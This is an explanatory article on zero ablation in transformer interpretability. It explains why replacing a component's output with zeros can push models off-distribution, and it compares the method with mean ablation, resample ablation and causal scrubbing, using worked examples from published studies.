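# Zero ablation in interpretability and why it pushes models off-distribution

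## What is zero ablation, and why did early circuit research use it?

Zero ablation tests how much one part of a neural network matters. A researcher sets that part's output to zero, leaves the rest of the network alone, and measures how much worse the network performs. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. Most of the debate about it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The method is simple and takes little compute, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that part before, in which case the zero itself causes some of the drop in performance.

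### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Inside a transformer, each position has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token at that position. The layers then add to this vector. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one, and copies over a transformed version of the information at those earlier positions. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately, passing its vector through a set of non-linear neurons.

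Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the same running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the predicted probabilities.

Each head contributes a separate term to its layer's output, but this is usually hard to see in program code, which stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives exactly the same answer. Each head's output is therefore a definite vector that a researcher can remove.

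Before later components receive the sum, a step called layer normalisation centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on every term in the sum, so removing one term slightly changes the scale of all the others.

### Measuring the damage

Ablation in general means replacing a component's activation, the vector it outputs on a given input, with something that carries no information about that input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the measurement an exact form. Write $M$ for the intact model, $M^{\setminus A}$ for the same model with component $A$ ablated, and $P$ for the average loss (a measure of prediction error) over the inputs of some task. The ablation loss gap is

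$$\Delta = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

Li and Janson compute both losses against the intact model's own predictions, so the gap measures how far the ablation moves the model from its original behaviour. Many researchers compute the losses against the correct answers instead, which can change the gap's sign. If a component makes the model worse at a task, removing it improves the model's answers, so the gap is negative when measured against the correct answers and positive when measured against the model's original predictions.

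For zero ablation the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the intact model on a set of inputs and record the loss.
2. Run it again on the same inputs. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its output with zeros, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream.
3. Let the later layers recompute their outputs from the altered stream.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.

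If the loss against the correct answers were 3.0 nats before ablation (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and 3.4 after, the difference would be 0.4 nats. Because of the third step, that figure includes both the component's own contribution to the logits and the effect of any changes in the later layers when its output is set to zero.

### Why zero came first

Most other replacement values require data. An average needs a set of inputs to average over, and an activation borrowed from another input needs that other input, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher picks. Researchers can use zero on any component and any task without choosing inputs. Because zero is the same on every input, it also cannot leak information about any of them.

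Another reason is that the residual stream makes zeroing a component's output about as literal a way as possible to run "the model without that component." Zeroing a whole layer in a residual network deletes one term from a sum and leaves the earlier terms intact, whereas in a network where each layer feeds only the next, it cuts off everything before that layer. Suppose the final sum is $x_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3$, where $x_0$ encodes the token and the other terms come from three successive components. Zeroing the second gives $x_0 + a_1 + a_3'$, where the last term changes because the third component now receives a different input.

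Zero was even easier to justify in the image classifiers where circuit research began, because many of them use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. The article *Curve Detectors* examines a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curves of a particular orientation, and reports that it fires in 11% of cases. Its output is zero the rest of the time, so zeroing it gives later layers the value they usually receive. This argument does not apply to attention heads, because their outputs do not pass through such a function.

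Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then studied how InceptionV1 builds these curve neurons. They worked out the algorithm from the network's weights. Their main result was a hand-written artificial version of the circuit, whose responses roughly match those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) cites *Curve Circuits* as an example of zero ablation, which it calls the simplest choice of replacement value.

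### Zeroing paths in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, starting with very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP blocks. If the attention patterns are held fixed and layer normalisation is ignored, the logits of such a model are a sum of contributions from different paths. One path runs straight from the token's encoding to the output, others pass through a single head, and others pass through a head in the first layer and then one in the second. The researchers suspected that the two-head paths hardly mattered and wanted to check this for all of them together. They could not do this by zeroing activations, because no activation in the network corresponds to a two-head path.

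They solved this by running the model repeatedly. The first run saves all the attention patterns. The second run fixes attention to those patterns and adds zeros to the stream in place of every head's output, while saving what each head would have added. Its loss is the loss of the direct path alone. The third run adds the saved outputs, which the heads computed from only the token encodings, so its loss reflects the direct path plus the single-head paths. Each further run includes paths one head longer, and the drop in loss from the previous run is the contribution of paths of that length.

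Two-head paths contributed little in this model, so the researchers focused on individual heads, especially those in the second layer. They cautioned that because the test freezes attention patterns, it cannot detect a first-layer head that matters by changing where a second-layer head attends. The most interesting heads in the model depended on this effect.

### The induction-head experiment

Those were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, and the induction head uses this to find the position after the first "cat".

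Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads account for in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens early in it, and scored it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. To identify induction heads, they ran each model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the logit of that following token.

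In models with more than one layer, the advantage of late tokens over early ones grew abruptly near the start of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, but some third change could have caused both. To test whether the heads were responsible, the team zeroed one head at a time in twelve small models, at snapshots taken throughout training. The models had one to six layers, and half were attention-only while the other half had MLP blocks. The study ran more than 50,000 ablations, each on 10,000 text examples. The team ran none on its full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than model size.

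They did this in two ways. In a full ablation, the model recomputes everything downstream of the zeroed head. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher records all attention patterns in an intact run and reuses them in a second run with the head zeroed, so removing the head can affect what later heads copy but not where they attend. The main results use pattern-preserving ablation. In an attention-only model, freezing the patterns makes each head linear, so zeroing a head is equivalent to subtracting every term that contains it from the logits, up to the rescaling by layer normalisation. However, this method understates the importance of heads that help determine where an induction head attends.

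In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the onset of the abrupt change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as strong and causal, which seems fair because zeroing a head in these models is close to subtracting its terms. For the small models with MLP blocks, they call the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. MLP neurons are non-linear, so removing a head no longer amounts to subtracting its terms. The results were also less consistent, and zeroing one induction head in the six-layer MLP model moved the in-context learning score in the opposite direction.

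Another result shows how much depends on the metric. Zeroing most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the preceding text. If ablation damages the model's use of general knowledge, the preceding text has more left to contribute, so the in-context learning score rises even though the model as a whole may have got worse.

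Later researchers repeated the experiment on bigger models and usually added a control that zeroes an equal number of random heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) zeroes the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in two open language models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the top 2% in each layer of models with up to a billion parameters. Li and Janson list eight papers that used zero ablation between 2019 and 2024, and Li and Subramani still used it in 2026.

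### Necessary parts and sufficient circuits

All of these head-zeroing experiments test whether a component is necessary by removing it and seeing whether performance drops. Much circuit research instead tests whether a circuit, a small set of components and the connections among them, carries out one behaviour. The natural test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues describe both tests, in which ablating the circuit should destroy performance and ablating everything else should preserve it.

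The best-known example of the second test is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence and direct a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name.

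The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's pairs of attention head and token position, so a sufficiency test replaces the outputs of the other 98.9% at once. The replacement value can therefore disrupt the model in far more places than when a researcher zeroes a single head.

A necessity test can also mislead, as the same circuit shows. GPT-2 small contains backup name movers that take over the copying when the regular ones are removed. A small drop in performance after an ablation may therefore mean either that the component was inactive or that another one compensated for its loss.

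IOI is still a standard test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and easy to score, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) intervenes on the published circuit's name mover heads.

These papers use the same terms for different methods. Olsson and colleagues call zeroing a head "knocking out" the head, and compare the method to gene knockouts in biology. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives "knockout" as a synonym for any kind of ablation. It describes zero ablation as the standard way to ablate and lists "pruning" as another name for it. Nanda warns that "pruning" sometimes means deleting a weight, one of the network's learned parameters. When Wang and colleagues knock out a component, they replace its activation with its average, because they considered zero an arbitrary value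 and found that it gave noisy results.

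## Why can a zero push the model off-distribution?

Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero seemed arbitrary. A more specific objection is that zero may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations the network produces on ordinary inputs. Later layers were trained on ordinary activations, so training did not determine how they should respond to a zero that never occurred.

### Constants that later layers rely on

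Neel Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a component may serve partly as a bias term, a constant that later layers depend on for every input. If an activation always lies between 100 and 102, setting it to zero could break the model on every task, including tasks for which the activation carries no useful information.

Some made-up numbers show how lopsided the result can be. Suppose the activation $a$ is 100 or 102 with equal chance, and a later unit computes $(a - 101) + c$, where $c$ comes from elsewhere in the network. In the intact network the first term is always $-1$ or $+1$. Zeroing $a$ makes it $-101$ every time, so the unit's output is off by 100 or by 102. The mean squared error is

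$$\frac{100^2 + 102^2}{2} = 10{,}202 = 101^2 + 1$$

The 1 is the variance of $a$, the error from no longer knowing which of the two values occurred. The other 10,201 is the square of the missing constant. A researcher who saw only the total would conclude that the activation gives the later unit a lot of information about the input, when it carries only one bit. For any unit that simply adds the activation in, the error from zeroing the activation is the square of its average plus its variance. The objection therefore matters most when the average is large compared with the spread.

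Language models contain activations like this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four enormous entries in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median entry has a magnitude of about 0.2. The researchers set these entries to zero at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as normal. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 5.47 to infinity on one standard text collection. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%.

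When Sun and colleagues instead fixed the four activations at their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%, so almost none of the damage from zeroing them came from losing information about the input. Intervening alone didn't explain the damage either, because zeroing four activations of middling size had no measurable effect. They also found that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that hold these huge values, which suggests one way the effect of losing a constant could spread through the whole model.

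These are extreme cases, and many zeros do far less harm. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, warn that a zero can be "highly unusual" and so send its own strong signal to later parts of the network. Yet when they zeroed 12 of the 11,611 connections between components in GPT-2 small to make it produce less toxic text, the loss on ordinary web text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280. Their search penalised worse performance on ordinary text, so it would have avoided connections where a zero is disruptive. The experiment therefore shows that harmless zeros exist but gives little idea of how common they are.

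### The effect on normalisation

A zero can also push the model off-distribution even if no later unit relies on a constant. If removing a large term shrinks the residual stream, layer normalisation divides the stream by a smaller factor, so the other components' contributions come out larger than before.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this does to the logit of the correct next token. Take a head whose output no later component reads. Let $D$ be its direct effect, the part of the correct token's logit that comes straight from the head's output, and let $S$ and $S'$ be the scaling factors before and after ablation. For a zero, their formula becomes

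$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

Without the change of scale, the logit would fall by $D$. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, and the head looks slightly harmful even though it was raising the correct token's logit. A small change of scale can have this effect because it multiplies the whole remaining logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

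Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They ran the model on a million tokens of text and kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect. Zeroing the head amplified the existing logits on all of these tokens. Replacing its output with its average did so on 98.75%, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on 90.66%. Their explanation is that components that predict the same token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum.

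Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive, as in the second calculation above. Attention and MLP blocks run in parallel in this model, so no later component could have responded, and only the normalisation can explain the rise. The researchers chose both heads because these heads show the effect well, and they note that zeroing does not always have such an extreme result.

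### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component was passing on. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which later layers process as if it carried real information about the input.

One of the two ways spoofing can happen is that the replacement leads the model to treat the input as a different one. Imagine a head that outputs nearly zero when no name in a sentence repeats and something large when one does. Zeroing it on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" would give later heads the signal for a sentence without a repeated name. Those heads would still work properly, but they would process the prompt as if no name repeated and get it wrong.

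The replacement may also be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. If a second, intact head still encodes that "John" appears twice, later layers receive a combination that never arose in training. Li and Janson argue that later activations can then become incoherent, because the model was never trained to respond sensibly to such a combination. A zero can therefore do harm even when it is a common value for the component on its own, as it is for the image neurons that are inactive most of the time, if it is unusual alongside everything else the network has computed about that input.

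In the example with 100 and 102, deletion accounts for 1 and spoofing for 10,201. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all the component's information about that input, so such replacements differ only in how much they spoof. Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, therefore uses the constant that does the least damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also lists the off-distribution problem as one of its three objections to ablating with zeros or averages.

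### Dropout and self-repair

Zeros may be less unfamiliar to a model trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step so that the network does not come to depend too heavily on any one of them. But Nanda writes in his glossary that ablating such a model may be unreliable, because it has learned to withstand missing activations. Ablation would then understate a component's importance. Dropout is also a poor match for ablation because standard dropout zeroes scattered numbers, while an ablation zeroes a head's entire output.

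Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The best-known case is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, which already copy the correct name weakly in the intact model. Ablating a regular name mover can also weaken the negative name movers, heads that lower the correct name's logit, and this further reduces the ablation's effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused self-repair.

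In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model to which that explanation can't apply, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Google DeepMind had trained it without any form of dropout. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared how much every later layer pushed towards the model's original answer before and after the replacement.

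In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a slightly later one to contribute more to the same answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these effects are strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2. It is less clear why a model trained without dropout would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in normal use. The researchers conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, creating a "natural dropout" that favors robustness.

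Self-repair is a problem for ablation in general, since this experiment used activations from other prompts rather than zeros. It makes a component look less important than it is, which counteracts the errors described so far, such as the exaggerated importance caused by a missing constant. A researcher cannot tell from a single loss figure how large each effect is.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in several families of models. They measure self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the final logit does not lose when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the change in later components exceeded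 the head's original contribution. Normalisation accounted for possibly 30% of self-repair. Small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel a head's output, and stop when the head is ablated, accounted for more. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain all of it.

### Counterweights in the intact model

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) proposes a single mechanism. According to the paper, some later units constantly counteract a component's signal and simply stop when an ablation removes it, rather than responding to damage.

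An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. The researchers therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the activations of these core neurons along a scale they call the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal activation, at $-1$ it has its activation on the opposite statement, and at 0 its activation is halfway between the two.

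If later units switched on in response to damage, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead they mostly followed straight lines,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is a unit's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, which makes them counterweights: the stronger the core signal, the more they oppose it. The other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses halfway between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

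The dose scale also measures how far a zero is from normal operation. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's two activations on a pair and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the present one, a zero delivers a dose of $2m/\Delta$. With the earlier values of 100 and 102, the dose is 101 on one input and $-101$ on the other, while the natural range is $-1$ to 1. Real neurons may be less extreme, but the data, not the researcher, determine the dose, so the same zero can be a small intervention on one input and a very large one on the next. This could account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

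Under the new account, a small drop in performance after ablation may correctly reflect a component's net contribution if another part of the model always cancels some of what the component adds. In that case, the direct effect overstates the component's contribution.

The main evidence is limited to one true-or-false task, with the verdict read at a single token. The researchers picked units whose weights already linked them to words for truth or falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. They also claim a linear response only between $-1$ and 1, because responses level off beyond that, and many zeros fall outside that range. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with a possible 30% in Rushing and Nanda's work, but the two figures come from different interventions. Moving a neuron towards its value on a matched statement may not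 shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head's output does.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution activation can be harmless. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common interventions, none of them zero ablation, all produced activations outside the natural distribution, and then investigated when this matters.

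A divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ gives the same output for $h$ and $h + v$ whenever $Wv = 0$, even if $h + v$ is off-distribution. Similarly, zeroing a component removes its usual constant, but this has no effect if nothing downstream depends on that constant.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They demonstrate this with a tiny network that has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their outputs sum to more than zero. The third unit never fires on natural inputs. The researchers took two inputs from class B and added the average difference between the classes, a standard way of turning one class into the other. Both inputs switched to class A, but one did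 so entirely through the third unit. Someone who checked only the network's answers would think the experiment had confirmed how it recognises class A, even though one of the two switches depended on a unit that natural inputs never activate.

Such a change can also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts but a third class in others, where the unaltered network would not have chosen it. Testing in a few contexts would miss this. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. An unnatural route may be acceptable for showing only that an intervention can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works. They had no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

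Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. The main tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which interventions gave the intended answer only because of a planted pathway. The study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

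An altered activation's distance from natural ones, measured at the point of intervention, was a poor indicator that the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. A plausible reason is that a planted pathway lets a small, normal-looking change alter the answer, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger change.

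Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the model while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When they spread a pathway over 128 neurons that each stayed within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version that compares whole patterns of activity scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those cases but stayed at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen consider this kind of pathway an open problem. It resembles the conflicting signals that Li and Janson describe.

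In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was a search for a direction in activation space that changes the answer. When Liu and Chen barred this search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because when planted neurons stayed within their usual ranges, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism.

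Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a particular answer, whereas zero ablation usually measures how much performance falls, so their rates do not directly apply to it. Their result on distance is still relevant. A researcher who finds that zero lies far from a head's usual outputs has reason to be suspicious, but needs to examine how later layers respond before attributing the drop to the zero. A zero close to the head's usual outputs does not rule out spoofing either.

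## What do mean ablation, resample ablation and causal scrubbing do instead?

If zero ablation does damage by removing a constant that later layers rely on, the simplest remedy is to leave the constant in place. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a chosen set of reference inputs. If $a(x)$ is the activation on input $x$ and $R$ is the reference set, the replacement is

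$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x' \in R} a(x')$$

Because $\bar{a}$ is the same on every input, it carries no information about the current input, but it still carries whatever the reference inputs have in common.

### Choosing the reference inputs

Li and Janson cite a 2020 paper by Ghorbani and Zou as an earlier use of mean ablation, with averages taken over the training data. Wang and colleagues needed to average over a narrower set of inputs in their study of the IOI circuit. They wanted to remove the information the model uses to choose which name to predict, and keep the rest, such as the sentence's grammar and the fact that a head is outputting a name at all.

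Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the signal that a name appears twice, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. A head that detects the repetition would still send that signal after the ablation.

Wang and colleagues therefore generated a second set of sentences from the same templates, with three unrelated names in place of two, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so their average no longer contains the signal. They also computed a separate average for each template. The same token position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another, and averaging across templates would have blurred grammatical information they wanted to keep.

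Mean ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on information that varies within the reference set, so the same head can look important with one set and unimportant with another.

### When the constant part should go too

Researchers who build circuits from sparse features (directions in activation space, found by a separate network, that each ideally represent one concept) have chosen mean ablation because it keeps features they are not studying out of the circuit. If every prompt in a task is Python code, for example, a feature for "this is Python" is constant across prompts, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include that feature and every other one the task needs on all prompts.

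Someone who wants that full list has a reason to prefer zero ablation. To find everything a model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch, they have to remove the constant parts too, because something in the network has to supply them. In the earlier example with 100 and 102, the later unit needs a value near 101.

The IOI circuit does not show what the model needs to do the task from scratch, because mean ablation still supplies the grammar and Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks intact. The model still performed well after ablation of any single MLP block other than the first, but it could not do the task when all the blocks after the first were ablated. Even for the question of what the model needs from scratch, the drop in performance after zeroing includes any harm done by the replacement value itself, which is called spoofing.

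### Where the mean fails

Nanda gives an example where mean ablation is no better than zero ablation. Suppose a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle centered on the origin, with the angle encoding some property of the input. Their mean is the origin, so mean ablation is identical to zero ablation. Later layers then receive a zero vector, although every natural activation has a length equal to the circle's radius.

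The mean is a typical value only if the activations cluster around it, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B do.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on another input, chosen at random, so the replacement is always a value the component really produces. The researcher repeats this for many random inputs and averages the results to get the final score. In the example with 100 and 102, mean ablation gives a squared error of 1, because 101 is always off by 1. Resampling gives an average squared error of 2, because the copied value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half.

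The component carries the same information in both experiments, so the higher figure under resampling does not reflect more information. For a unit that adds the activation to its output, mean ablation produces an expected squared error equal to the activation's variance, and resampling produces twice that. The additional error comes from spoofing, because the resampled activation carries information about a different input.

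In general, let $L(x, v)$ be the loss on input $x$ when the component outputs $v$. Mean ablation measures the loss at the average activation, and resampling measures the average of the losses:

$$L(x, \bar{a}) \quad\text{against}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x' \in R}\left[L(x, a(x'))\right]$$

Mean ablation and resample ablation give the same average loss if the loss is a linear function of the activation. If the loss curves upwards, as squared error does, resampling gives a higher average loss. In a deep network, either method can give the higher loss. Some researchers see mean ablation as a way to approximate the average over many resampled runs with less compute. Others defend it because each resampled run pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its output on a prompt about Alice raises Alice's logit.

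### Redwood's objections to zeros and means

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues for resampling based on what researchers usually mean when they say that a component doesn't matter. They mean that the behaviour may rely on the general distribution of the component's activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. Resampling keeps that distribution but breaks the link to the input. Researchers rarely mean that the network makes no use of the component's output at all, which would imply that they could replace the output with enormous numbers and expect no change.

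*Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, gives three objections to zero and mean ablation in an appendix. One is that both values can be off-distribution. In its example, a cloud of two-dimensional activations, neither the zero nor the mean falls among the natural points. Nanda's circle illustrates the same problem. However, the geometry alone does not determine how much harm follows. A later unit that only adds the activation in still works properly when the activation is set to 101, a value it never takes naturally.

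These values can also move the score in either direction. Suppose a model estimates a number, and one of its modules is irrelevant on the data under study. Holding that module at its mean, a value it never took in training, raises every estimate by 2. If the intact model's estimate is 3 too high, the error grows to 5 and the module looks useful. If the estimate is 3 too low, the error shrinks to 1 and the module looks harmful. Resampling the module's activation avoids both mistakes here, because the module's natural values make no difference to the estimate.

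Mean ablation still replaces an activation with a constant, which removes variation that the model may depend on. Suppose a model trained with dropout computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both trigger the fallback, so performance barely drops and M2 looks irrelevant. Resample ablation does not trigger the fallback, so the model uses a wrong value from M2 and performs much worse.

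The Redwood researchers call this last example somewhat unrealistic. In real models self-repair can occur under resampling too, as the Hydra effect did.

Resampling can also push a model off-distribution. Each borrowed activation is natural for its component, but it comes from a different text than the activations around it, so it can conflict with them. Resampling can also disturb normalisation, as it did in Rushing and Nanda's test on Pythia-160M.

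The Redwood appendix concedes part of this. It says the mixed inputs should stay "somewhat reasonable" and keep some of their usual correlations, but that it is unclear which correlations matter.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* points out that ordinary ablations are suited to testing claims about which components matter, but generally not claims about what information each component processes. Causal scrubbing extends resampling to test claims of the second kind.

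Take a network that receives three numbers and has to decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two checks. Component C and the third number supposedly play no part. The test runs as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. One graph describes the network's actual computation, a simpler graph describes the proposed explanation, and a mapping pairs each node of the explanation with a component. Components without a partner count as unimportant.
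2. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes", and the final output will be scored against it.
3. Work back from the output. The output depends on D, so draw another input for which D's combined check gives the same result, such as (8, 0, 4).
4. Go one step further back, to A and B. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one that agrees on whether the second number exceeds 3, such as (9, 2, 5).
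5. Fill in everything unimportant from random inputs. C takes its activation from any input at all. A needs only the 4 from its input, so its other two numbers can come from anywhere, and B likewise needs only the 2.
6. Compute D and the output from this mixture, record the loss, and average over many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay close to the intact model's, even though the activations come from many different inputs. The algorithm makes as many swaps as the hypothesis permits. A more detailed hypothesis usually permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. The swaps require an exact match on the claimed feature, so the method cannot test a feature so specific that no other input in the data shares it.

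### Reading the score

The Redwood team reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The result can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it is only a convenient scale for comparing hypotheses.

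One of the team's test cases was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The most detailed version also covered how these heads obtain their information. The intact model had a loss of 0.0003, shuffled answers gave 4.30, and the scrubbed model had 1.22, so the score was

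$$\frac{4.30 - 1.22}{4.30 - 0.0003} \approx 72\%$$

Because 26% of the strings were balanced, a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of it being balanced would have a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed model has a higher loss because it is very confident even when it is wrong. It still classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the explanation did capture something.

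*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tested hypotheses about the induction heads described earlier, using a two-layer attention-only model and tokens where continuing a repeated sequence tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and resampling the induction heads' outputs raised it to 0.213. The researchers measured what percentage of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis restored. These percentages are not comparable with those for brackets, which use a different scale.

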